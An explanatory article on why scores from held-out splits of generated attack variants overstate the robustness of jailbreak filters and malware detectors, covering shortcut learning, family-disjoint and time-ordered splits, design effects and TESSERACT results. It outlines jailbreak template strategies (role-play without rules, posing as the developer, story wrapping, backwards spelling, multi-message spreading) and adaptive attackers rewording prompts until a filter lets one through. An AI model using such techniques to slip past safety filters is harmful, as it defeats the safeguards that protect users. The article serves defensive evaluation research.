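# Why held-out splits of generated attack variants can overstate AI robustness

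## What does a test on held-out attack variants measure?

A held-out split is the part of a data set that developers keep out of a machine-learning model's training and use afterwards to score the model. Developers use these splits to test defences such as malware detectors, which separate harmful programs from harmless ones, and jailbreak filters, which look for prompts that trick a large language model into answering requests it was trained to refuse. Because real attacks can be scarce and slow to collect, developers often use a program or another language model to generate thousands of variations on known attacks, then train the defence on most of them and score it on the rest. That score is a fair estimate of how well the defence will handle more output from the same generator. It can be far higher than the defence would score against kinds of attack that were not in its training data,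 and robustness usually includes handling those attacks too.

### Training, tuning and scoring a detector

A detector scores each input, giving higher scores to inputs that look more like attacks. To build one, developers gather labelled examples of attacks and benign (harmless) inputs and divide them into training, validation and test sets. A learning algorithm adjusts the detector so that its scores match the labels in the training set as closely as possible. The developers then use the validation set to make choices that training leaves open, such as which of several candidate detectors to keep and how high a score must be to raise an alarm. They use the test set only at the end, to measure how well the finished detector performs.

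In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences against a list of ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. One of the ten is choosing settings or alarm thresholds on the test set. The detector's score is then partly due to choices that fit those particular examples, and it may do worse on live traffic. Making these choices on a separate validation set prevents this.

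Most developers split their data at random. The justification is statistical, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three conditions for it. The test data must be independent of the model, so none of it may be used in training. The test examples must be drawn independently from a single probability distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed). And there must be enough of them for the average error on the test set to be close to the average error on new data.

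Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, can be used to work out how many test examples are enough. In the form that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives, the true error rate exceeds the test error by at most √(ln(2/δ) / 2m), with probability at least 1 − δ, where m is the number of test examples. For δ = 5%, the margin is 9.6 percentage points with 200 test examples and just under one point with 20,000. The "true error rate" is the error rate on the distribution that supplied the test examples, so a team learns nothing about inputs from elsewhere by enlarging the test set.

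Shuffling can also change which distribution a test measures performance on. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes how this happened with MNIST, a standard computer vision benchmark of handwritten digits. In the original data, the training digits came from two thousand US Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high-school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two sources and then split the mixture. The original split measured how well a model trained on one population's handwriting could read another's, while the new split measures how well it reads more digits from the mixture it was trained on. Both are reasonable things to measure, but a good result on the new split is no evidence about how well the model would read a third group's handwriting.

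### Five templates, a thousand prompts

In an invented example, a team applies the same shuffle to jailbreak attacks. It starts with five templates, each a fixed text with a gap for a request. Depending on the template, the attacker tells the model to play a character without rules, claims to be the model's developer, wraps the request in a story, asks for the answer as computer code, or spells the request backwards. The team puts each of 200 harmful requests into every template, which makes 1,000 attack prompts. It shuffles them, trains a detector on 800 and tests it on the other 200.

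A generator is the program, model, template set or procedure that produces the attack examples. Here it is the set of five templates with its list of requests. An attack family is a group of attacks that share a method or a code base, such as one malware lineage or one jailbreak strategy. In the example, each template produces one family. A variant is one attack within a family, such as the role-play template filled in with request number 17.

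After the shuffle, each template has about 160 prompts in the training set and about 40 in the test set. The chance that any template is missing from the test set is below one in 10<sup>20</sup>, and the chance that one is missing from the training set is smaller still, so both sets contain all five templates. Each request occurs in five prompts, and for more than 99% of test prompts the training set contains the same request in another template, so only the pairing of request and template is new. If the benign examples are ordinary user questions with no template, a detector can get a perfect score by recognising the fixed text of the five templates and ignoring the requests.

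This is a same-generator split, meaning that the training and test data come from one generator. The team could instead have used a family-disjoint split, in which no family appears in both the training and test sets. The backwards-spelling template, for example, would then go entirely into the test set. They could also have used a time-ordered split, in which every training example is older than every test example.

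Researchers build data sets by this kind of multiplication. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) combines 100 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak prompts to get 2,000 test samples, and 217 further questions with the same 20 prompts to get 4,340, though those prompts were unseen in training. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, come closer to the toy example. They train probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Their jailbreak data set holds about two million examples, made by placing requests inside 261 jailbreak wrappers, and each probe learns from between 32 and one million of them. Each request appears only in training or only in test, but the same wrappers can appear in both. However, every harmful request has a harmless twin that shares most of its words and sits in an identical wrapper, so a probe cannot get a perfect score by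 recognising wrappers alone. The test therefore measures whether a probe can recognise harm inside familiar wrappers, which is harder than spotting the wrapper, but it does not cover unfamiliar ones.

### Three kinds of new attack

Attacks on a deployed defence can be new in different ways. An attack can be a new variant of a known family, such as the role-play template around a request nobody has tried. It can belong to a new family, such as a sixth template that spreads the request over ten innocent-looking messages. Or it can come from an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence. For example, when the filter blocks a role-play prompt, the attacker keeps rewording it until a version gets through. An adaptive attacker may stay inside a known family or leave it, but either way the attack depends on the defence, so no collection that predates the defence can contain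 it.

When the training and test attacks come from the same generator, a held-out split tests only new variants of known attack families, and only the variants that generator produces. If someone paraphrases a role-play template by hand, the new prompt belongs to the same family, but the split doesn't test it, because it didn't come from the generator.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reflects this difference in its benchmark by using separate test sets. The defences learn from a few observed jailbreaks and many imitations written by a language model. One test set applies the same six attack strategies to new harmful requests. Another alters the strategies. For example, where the training attacks hide a request in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, the altered attacks use Morse code. Peng and colleagues intend the altered set to simulate attackers who modify a jailbreak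 to get past an updated defence. This set goes beyond what the original generator produces, but its alterations are part of the benchmark's design and don't respond to any particular defence, so it is better read as a test on distant variants.

To test on a new attack family, researchers have to leave that whole family out of training. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) sets aside all prompts of one jailbreak type, trains a classifier on the rest and tests it on the held-out type. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) splits a jailbreak corpus from nine sources twice, first at random and then with four sources for training and the other five for testing. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, compares folds in which every attack mechanism appears in both the training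 and test data with folds that each leave one family out of training. It treats the score from the mixed folds as a measure of how well a detector fits the corpus, and only the score from the leave-one-out folds as a measure of generalization.

Any claim about new attack families depends on where researchers draw the line between one family and the next. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, test jailbreak detectors on twelve families, but three of these are a single persuasion technique in versions from three different language models, and a stricter count would merge them. A family withheld from the training set may also have appeared in a detector's pretraining data. *Escalate or Close* (2026) withholds one type of web attack at a time from training, calibration and the choice of every threshold, but some of the detectors it studies are pretrained language models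 whose providers do not fully document the pretraining data. Such a model may have learned to recognize cross-site scripting during pretraining even if the researchers never gave it an example.

Family-disjoint tests also leave out adaptive attackers. Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker submits published jailbreak prompts and does not optimise against the detector.

### Thresholds, rates and scores

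Suppose the toy test set holds 200 benign prompts alongside its 200 attacks. The developers choose a decision threshold, and the detector flags any input that scores above it. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. At the chosen threshold, the detector flags 190 of the 200 attacks, so its detection rate (also called recall or true positive rate) is 95%. It wrongly flags 4 of the 200 benign prompts, so its false positive rate is 2%. Judging a detector requires both rates, since one that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) reports both for its malware detector, which finds 94.48% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%.

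F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, which is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks. In the example, precision is 190 out of 194, or 98%, and F1 is 0.96. If the same 200 attacks are mixed with 20,000 benign prompts, the same detector raises 400 false alarms, so its precision falls to 32% and its F1 to 0.48. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) show this effect in *TESSERACT* with Drebin, an Android malware detector. In one of their comparisons, Drebin's F1 is 0.80 when malware makes up 90% of the test set and 0.39 when it makes up 10%, which is close to their estimate for real Android apps. F1 scores are therefore not comparable between test sets with different shares of attacks.

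The area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC) doesn't depend on a single threshold. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If every attack in a test scores above 95 of 100 benign prompts and below the other five, the AUC is 0.95. But an operator who can tolerate at most four false alarms per hundred benign prompts would have to set the threshold above every attack's score, and the detector would catch none of them.

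Tehabsim and colleagues observed almost this case in practice. On the language model Llama-3, one detector had an AUC of 0.918 for a family of attacks that append a special suffix to the request, but it flagged only 0.2% of them at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives. On Llama-2, moving the threshold slightly, from 5.4% to 7.6% false positives, raised detection of that family from 11% to 100%. They also found that the false positive rate depends on the benign data used to set the threshold. When they set it for 5% false positives on a curated set of instructions, the same detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model.

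Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim against the whole defended system. If the filter stops 190 of 200 attempts and the language model refuses 4 of the remaining 10, 6 attempts succeed and the rate is 3%, although the filter missed 5%. For jailbreaks, another model usually judges whether an attempt succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six common automatic judges and points out that they use different definitions of a successful jailbreak, so reported rates can depend substantially on which judge a study uses. Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand 40 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, and only 3 met their stricter standard of actionable harm. A low attack success rate also needs to be read alongside a measure of how the system handles harmless requests, because a system that refuses every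 request has a rate of zero. Peng and colleagues set the threshold for their strongest defence to keep the original system's refusal rate.

### Why the evidence begins with malware

To measure how much a same-generator score exceeds performance on new families, researchers need attacks with known dates and families, collected over a period long enough for the attacks to change. Malware research has such data. Joyce and colleagues cite learned malware detectors from as early as 2001, and their collection holds 3.2 million files, each with the date it was first submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Most of the malicious files are labeled with one of 6,787 families, and 75 families with at least ten files each appear only in the final twelve weeks, which serve as the test period. Kan and colleagues study five years of data from a dated archive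 of more than 22 million Android apps. With such data, researchers can compare a detector's score on a random split with its score on later files or on families absent from the training data. The labels are imperfect because they come from antivirus products whose results sometimes conflict. Jailbreak prompts for chatbots, by contrast, have only a few years of history, and their collectors have not agreed on a common list of families.

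## Why do thousands of variants from one generator say little about new attacks?

A score from a same-generator split can mislead in two ways, and a larger test set fixes neither. The score can be biased because it averages only over attack families that were in the detector's training data. It can also look more precise than it is, because thousands of variants of a few families provide much less information than thousands of unrelated attacks.

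### The families that the test leaves out

Suppose that a share p of the attacks reaching a deployed detector belong to families absent from its training data, and that the rest belong to families it was trained on. Then

deployed miss rate = (1 − p) × (miss rate on known families) + p × (miss rate on new families).

A same-generator split estimates only the miss rate on known attack families. If a detector misses 1% of attacks from known families and 40% from new ones, and the share p of attacks that come from new families is 10%, its miss rate in deployment is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. The split would give an estimate of 1%. New families account for about four fifths of the misses in deployment. The gap is p × (40% − 1%), or 3.9 points, and it doesn't depend on the number of test examples, so generating more variants doesn't reduce it.

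The formula is a case of the law of total probability and holds for any detector. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses the same decomposition for the accuracy of classifiers in general. It defines "new" more broadly, treating a category as unsupported if the training data contain fewer examples of it than a threshold τ. This suits attack data, where many families are tiny. Of the 6,787 malware families in Joyce and colleagues' collection, 3,124 have five files or fewer, and together these contain at most about 1% of the files with a family label.

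The same collection gives a rough estimate of p for malware. The 75 sizeable families that appear only in its test period account for 2,709 of the 303,000 malicious test files, or 0.9%. This is an undercount because it omits smaller new families and because about 16% of the malicious files in the collection have no family label. Still, a detector that missed all 2,709 files would lose less than one percentage point of its overall detection rate, a drop that a developer who looked only at the average would hardly notice.

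The value of p depends on what attackers choose to send. People who reuse old malware or copy published jailbreaks keep it low. But an attacker who finds that known templates work 1% of the time and a new approach works 40% of the time has good reason to send only the new one. For that attacker, p is 1 and the miss rate is 40%.

Kaur (2026) makes the general point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a test with no harmful results sets no limit on the rate of harm in deployment. The inputs that cause harm may be extremely rare in the test but make up almost everything the deployed system receives. To conclude anything about deployment, an evaluator has to assume something about how deployment inputs relate to test inputs.

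### How a detector learns the template instead of the attack

The 40% miss rate was invented for the example, but relying on a shortcut is a well-understood way for a detector to miss that many attacks or more. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but has no lasting link to what makes an input an attack. In the five-template data set, every role-play prompt might begin with the same phrase, such as an instruction to answer as a character without rules. About 160 training attacks would then contain the phrase, and no benign prompt would.

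Training adjusts the detector in whatever way reduces its errors on the training set. Giving weight to the marker phrase removes about 160 errors at once. Recognizing from the request itself that someone wants help with a crime requires subtler features, each of which helps with fewer examples. Once the detector recognizes all five templates by their fixed text, it makes no training errors, so further training does little to make it use the requests.

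Such a detector flags all 200 held-out attacks. But prompts from a sixth template, such as the one that spreads a request over ten messages, contain none of the markers, so the detector flags them no more often than it flags ordinary questions. The shortcut may also make the detector flag harmless prompts, such as a novelist's request for dialogue for a character without rules.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) demonstrates the mechanism with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network easily classified new images with the same pattern. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned the positions.

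At least three rules would have worked on the original images: shape, position and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test on more images of the same kind cannot show which rule a network uses, so Geirhos and colleagues conclude that researchers need test data that differ systematically from the training data. They also argue that shortcuts persist when a data set grows by orders of magnitude, because its systematic biases grow with it. If the jailbreak team filled its templates with 20,000 requests instead of 200, the marker phrases would still predict the label perfectly.

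In a real case they describe, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Researchers have also measured shortcuts in detectors of malicious prompts.

Some shortcuts can be avoided. A convolutional network, which applies the same operations to every part of an image, could not have relied on position in the star and moon experiment. A team can also build data that makes a shortcut useless, as Wu and Wei did by pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one. But a team can design against only the shortcuts it has thought of. A detector that relies on a different shortcut can score as well on a same-generator split as one that recognises harmful requests.

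### A ceiling on the error after a shift

Learning theory gives a limit on how much worse a classifier can do when its inputs change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a source distribution D<sub>S</sub>, which supplies the training data, and a target distribution D<sub>T</sub>, where the classifier has to work. For any classifier h in a class H of possible classifiers, they prove that

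ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + ½ d<sub>HΔH</sub>(D<sub>S</sub>, D<sub>T</sub>) + λ.

The error on the target is at most the error on the source, plus half the divergence between the two distributions, plus a constant λ. This constant is the smallest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H works well on both old and new attacks, so there is little point in training on the old ones.

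Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs in H. It is large when two classifiers that agree on the training distribution often disagree on the new one.

For example, suppose half of the inputs in each distribution are attacks, which come from the five known templates in the source and from the sixth in the target. One rule flags the five marker phrases, and another flags harmful requests without error. The two rules always agree on source inputs but disagree on every target attack, which is half of all target inputs. No pair of rules can produce a bigger difference, because the benign half is the same in both distributions. The divergence is therefore 1, which contributes 0.5 to the bound. The source error and λ are both zero, so the bound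 allows a target error of up to 50%.

The marker rule's target error is exactly 50%, the most the bound allows, because it classifies every benign prompt correctly and misses every attack. The rule that flags harmful requests has the same source error and therefore the same 50% bound, but its target error is zero. The bound correctly limits how high the target error could be, but a developer cannot use it to tell which of the two detectors training has produced.

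The bound is also hard to evaluate in practice. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate this kind of divergence without labels, by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate this classifier is, the further apart the distributions are. Estimating from samples adds another term to the bound, 4√((2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′), where m′ is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, d is the VC dimension of H (a measure of how many different patterns its classifiers can fit), and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With a VC dimension of 100, 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 1.8. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out, and large neural networks can fit many more patterns than this class.

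A developer also needs a sample of target inputs to estimate the divergence, and labels for them to estimate λ. Neither exists for an attack family that nobody has seen yet. An adaptive attacker picks the target distribution after the detector is in place. The inequality still holds for that distribution, but the divergence can be as large as the attacker can make it.

### Estimating the share of unseen families

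The mixture formula also needs a value for p, and statisticians have a simple estimator for a closely related quantity. Alan Turing developed it while breaking the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a straightforward justification for it, but Good later forgot the details. If a collection holds n attacks, and f<sub>1</sub> of the families in it occur exactly once, then

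chance that the next attack belongs to an unseen family ≈ f<sub>1</sub> / n.

One way to see why is to remove each attack from the collection in turn and check whether its family still occurs among the other n − 1. The family disappears only if the attack was its sole member, so a share f<sub>1</sub>/n of the attacks would have been new to someone who had collected all the others.

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six meanings, of which one occurs eight times, two occur twice and three occur only once. These three singletons put the estimated probability of an unseen meaning at 3/15, or 20%, close to the true probability of 21% in the example. But one singleton more or fewer would have moved the estimate to 27% or 13%, so Vipulanandan and colleagues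 warn that it is fragile in small samples. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, according to *NOVA* (2026), so a collection of 100 attacks leaves an uncertainty on the order of ten percentage points.

Software testers apply the estimator to fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs to make other software fail. *STADS* (2018) sorts these inputs into "species" and uses the formula to estimate the chance that the next one belongs to an undiscovered species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if a campaign has not yet exposed an error, this estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input will expose one. Both figures apply only to inputs from the same fuzzer, so a different fuzzer or a human attacker may still find an error quickly.

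The same restriction applies to attack generators. In the five-template data set, each template occurs 200 times, so f<sub>1</sub> is zero and so is the estimated chance of a new family. That estimate is correct for the generator, which will never produce a sixth template, but it can't be used to predict what attackers will do.

An estimate of p has to start from attacks that people have actually used. Even then, the formula assumes that the next attack comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and counts from Joyce and colleagues show how this can fail. Their training set has at most 6,712 families and at least 1.05 million malicious files with a family label. If every family occurred only once, the formula would estimate that 0.64% of new malicious files come from unseen families. The real estimate must be lower, because many families are far larger. Yet in the next twelve weeks,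 the 75 new families alone supplied 0.9% of malicious files. The most likely explanation is that new families came into circulation, which a count of families seen only once in the past can't account for.

The answer also depends on how finely researchers divide attacks into families. Pal and colleagues, whose main data come from wearable motion sensors, sorted the same 1,533 recordings into 14 categories, then 44, then 78. Each finer division increased the share of the data in thinly covered categories. Similarly, counting every rewording of a jailbreak as its own family will give a higher estimate of p than putting all role-play prompts into one family.

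The estimate is even less reliable when attackers can choose their attacks. The formula extrapolates from the rate at which new families have appeared so far, but a defence that blocks the old families gives attackers a reason to invent new ones faster.

### Ten thousand variants that count as 33

A team can avoid the bias by testing on a fair sample of the families that matter and keeping those families out of the training data. It can still be badly wrong about how precise its score is, because variants of one family tend to be caught or missed together.

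Let m be the number of variants per family and ρ the correlation between the results for two variants of the same family. The variance of the measured detection rate is then larger than it would be for independent attacks by the factor

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The 1 represents each result's own variance, and the rest its correlation with the m − 1 other variants in its family. The formula comes from survey sampling, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes it to the statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attacks that would provide the same information.

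With 20 families of 500 variants and a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.6 = 300.4, so the 10,000 test examples provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. If the measured detection rate is 95%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 0.4 percentage points for 10,000 independent examples and about 7 points for 33.

A correlation (ρ) of 0.6 is plausible. A detector that catches 99% of the variants in 19 families and 20% in the twentieth has an overall detection rate of 95% and a ρ of about 0.6. If it caught everything in 19 families and nothing in the twentieth, ρ would be 1, and the 10,000 examples would provide exactly as much information about the detection rate as 20 independent examples.

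Generating more variants per family barely raises the effective sample size. At ρ = 0.6, ten variants of each of the 20 families make 200 test examples with an effective size of 31. Going from ten variants to 500 adds 9,800 examples but raises the effective size by only two. With K families, the effective size stays below K/ρ, which is 33.3 here, no matter how many variants are generated. Each additional family raises that limit by about 1.7.

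Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect in ordinary tests of language models, where several questions often share a text. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. Solving the design-effect formula for ρ gives rough values of 0.54, 0.28 and 0.09. Because these values come from exam questions rather than attacks, they show only that the correlation varies widely and can be high.

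Even low correlations greatly reduce the effective sample size when families are large. Kaur applies the formula to safety tests whose prompts come from templates and paraphrase families. With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. With 500 per family and the same ρ, 10,000 examples would have an effective sample size of about 196.

The 7-point margin is itself rough. Adding it to 95% gives more than 100%, which shows that the normal approximation behind it is unreliable here. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals based on this approximation fail in small clustered evaluations, even with Miller's correction. *GYROval* reports that standard errors adjusted for clustering tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and gives about 50 as the usual minimum, well above the 20 families here. Kaur likewise treats the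 effective sample size as a first approximation and recommends modeling the correlation directly.

The correction and its wide margin apply if the team wants to make a claim about attack families in general, because it has a sample of only 20. If it only wants to know how its detector does on further variants of those 20 families, the families are fixed and the margin of 0.4 points is about right.

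Correcting for the design effect does not remove bias. When the test families were also in the training data, the correction widens the interval but leaves it centred on the detection rate for known families. The detector in the first example would score 99% on its split and catch 60% of attacks from new families. A wider interval around 99% better reflects the uncertainty about known families, but it still does not estimate the detection rate for new ones.

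### When the detector misses no family

A clean result on unfamiliar families is weaker evidence than it looks. Say that a detector misses a family if it catches fewer than half of its variants, and that it has just been through K families, all absent from training, without missing one. If it would miss a share q of all families, the chance of this clean result is (1 − q)<sup>K</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives the upper 95% confidence limit:

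q = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/K</sup>.

The limit is 14% for K = 20. It would be 45% for the five templates in the jailbreak example if they had all been new to the detector. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 families, and getting it below 1% takes 299. The approximation 3/K is close enough for most purposes, and Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A team that entered its 10,000 variants into the formula as if they were independent would get a limit of 0.03%, which is more than 400 times too low.

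The limit is valid only if the K families are drawn independently from the same population that future families will come from. Attack families seldom meet this condition, because attackers borrow from each other and collectors find the popular attacks first. Counting related families separately makes the limit too low. If three of twelve families are one technique, as in the jailbreak test by Tehabsim and colleagues, K falls from 12 to 10 and the limit for a clean result rises from 22% to 26%.

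An adaptive attacker does not draw families at random. Kaur notes that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each adjusted based on the last, has run one trial, not a hundred, so a long attack session adds little to K. The attacker also needs only one family that works. If the detector would miss 14% of families, someone who tries ten unrelated ones has a 78% chance of finding at least one that gets through, and can then use only that family.

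## How far do malware detectors fall when they are tested on later samples?

Android malware detectors score much lower on samples that appeared after their training data than on a random split. In the best-known study, F1 fell from about 0.85 to below 0.5. Scores on Windows and PDF files have fallen much less, though over shorter periods. These drops reflect everything that changed after the training data: new attack families, new variants of old ones, and new kinds of harmless software.

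### The same apps, shuffled and in order of date

In TESSERACT, Kan and colleagues used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They labelled an app malicious if at least four of VirusTotal's antivirus products flagged it and benign if none did, and they left out apps flagged by one to three. About 10% of the apps are malicious, which is within the 6% to 16% range of estimates for Android as a whole.

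The two detectors tested, Drebin and DeepDrebin, use the same features of an app, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. Drebin is a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature a weight and flags an app if the weights of its features add up to more than a threshold. DeepDrebin feeds the features into a neural network.

Kan and colleagues first scored Drebin and DeepDrebin with ten-fold cross-validation, a common variation on the random split. The researcher shuffles the data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test set. Drebin's F1 was 0.85 and DeepDrebin's was 0.84. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 to 2018, F1 fell to 0.47 for Drebin and 0.36 for DeepDrebin.

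Cross-validation produces high scores partly because it puts nearly every family into the training data. When the data is divided into ten parts, a test sample from a family of n has no relative in the training data only if the other n − 1 samples all landed in the same part. The chance of that is about 1 in 10<sup>n−1</sup>, which is 10% for a family of two, 1% for a family of three and 0.01% for a family of five. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) counts 492 families among the 26,387 malicious apps in this collection, an average of more than 50 apps per family. In a time-ordered split, by contrast, a family that first appeared in 2016 contributes nothing to the 2014 training data, however large it later became.

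The first version of Kan and colleagues' study, published in 2019 by five of the same researchers, used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.58, and the F1 of MaMaDroid, a detector that models which functions in an app call which others, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

### Three constraints on a realistic test

TESSERACT sets three constraints. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. Within each test period, the benign and malicious samples must come from the same dates. The share of malware in the test set must be close to its real-world share. The table gives the F1 scores that Kan and colleagues obtained when they met or violated these constraints.

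| Test setting | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| All three constraints met | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Test also includes apps older than the training data | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 90% malware in the test set | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 90% malware in the training and test sets | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation, 90% malware throughout | 0.98 | 0.98 |

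Breaking the time-order rule by training on later samples raises the score because a detector that has learned from newer malware can easily catch the older malware it descends from. Kan and colleagues accept that a detector should catch old malware too, but they consider this a misleading sign of how well it will catch future malware.

The rule that benign and malicious apps must come from the same period guards against detectors using an app's age as a shortcut. If the benign apps are mostly newer, a detector can tell them apart by whether they call functions that Android added after most of the malicious apps were made. In the 2019 version, breaking this rule raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77 and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.65. On the larger collection, it lowered Drebin's score and hardly changed DeepDrebin's, probably because a feature that reveals an app's age helps only if it is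 related to malware in the same way in the training and test sets. Since the error can raise or lower a score, a reader who finds it in a published experiment cannot correct the score for it.

An unrealistically high share of malware raises precision, and therefore F1, because there are fewer benign apps to cause false alarms. Combined with cross-validation, a 90% share brings both detectors to 0.98, close to the scores of up to 0.99 in earlier papers.

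The last constraint applies only to the test set, so developers may train on any mix of malware and benign apps. Kan and colleagues found that a higher share of malware in training can help a little. Raising it from 10% to 55% reduced the number of malicious apps that Drebin missed over four years from 13,251 to 10,409, but increased false alarms from 3,201 to 12,053.

### Area under time

A single F1 for a four-year test doesn't show when the detector failed. Kan and colleagues therefore compute the score for each month and summarise the months as the area under time (AUT), which is the area under the curve of monthly scores, scaled so that a perfect detector gets 1:

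AUT = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ (P<sub>k</sub> + P<sub>k+1</sub>) / 2, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1.

N is the number of months and P<sub>k</sub> is the score in month k. Suppose the monthly F1 scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. They add up to 2.10, and dividing by three gives an AUT of 0.70.

A detector that scored 0.70 every month would have the same AUT, and so would one that improved from 0.5 to 0.9. AUT is an average, so it has to be read alongside the monthly curve. It also weights every month equally, however many samples the month contains. The TESSERACT collection has only 75 apps for December 2016, and when Chow and colleagues left that month out, one detector's AUT rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

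Over all 48 months, Drebin and DeepDrebin have almost the same AUT for F1, at 0.50 and 0.49, although Drebin's F1 score for the whole test period is clearly higher, at 0.47 compared with 0.36. Drebin's AUT for F1 falls from 0.72 in the first year to 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in the third and fourth. Most of the loss is missed malware. Over the four years, Drebin's AUT is 0.75 for precision but 0.39 for the detection rate.

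Drebin's AUT for the first three months is 0.75, ten points below its cross-validation score. Some of that initial drop may come from a smaller training set rather than changes in the apps. Cross-validation trains on nine tenths of five years of data, while the time-ordered test trains on a single year, with about a quarter as many apps. The smaller training set can't explain the later fall to 0.39, because the detector and its training data stay the same throughout. The decline is also uneven, with Drebin's quarterly AUT dropping to 0.31 at the start of the third year, climbing back to 0.55 late in the fourth, and ending at 0.14.

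Kan and colleagues also retrained the detectors each month on all earlier apps, with correct labels. The AUT over 48 months was then 0.79 for Drebin and 0.82 for DeepDrebin, not far below cross-validation. The cross-validation score is thus a rough guide to how a detector performs when somebody keeps it fully up to date, which in this experiment meant labelling about 200,000 apps. Labelling only the 1% of each month's apps with the least certain predictions, just under 2,000 in total, still raised the AUT to 0.63 for Drebin and 0.65 for DeepDrebin.

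### How much depends on the choice of years

A time-ordered test usually splits the samples at one date, and the result can depend heavily on which date the researcher picks. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. Using the TESSERACT collection, they trained detectors on each year from 2014 to 2017 and tested them on the following year. The table shows the AUT of F1 for four of their five detectors.

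| Detector | 2014→2015 | 2015→2016 | 2016→2017 | 2017→2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

MalScan, which analyses the network of function calls in an app, ranks first when the test year is 2018 and last when it is 2015 or 2016. A paper that reported only one test year could support either ranking. Chow and colleagues propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of the AUT over several successive splits, which they call average area under time (A-AUT). With four splits the standard deviation is a rough estimate, but it at least shows that DeepDrebin's 0.82 is not typical. They surveyed 42 Android malware data sets and found that only seven had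 been evaluated on more than one temporal split.

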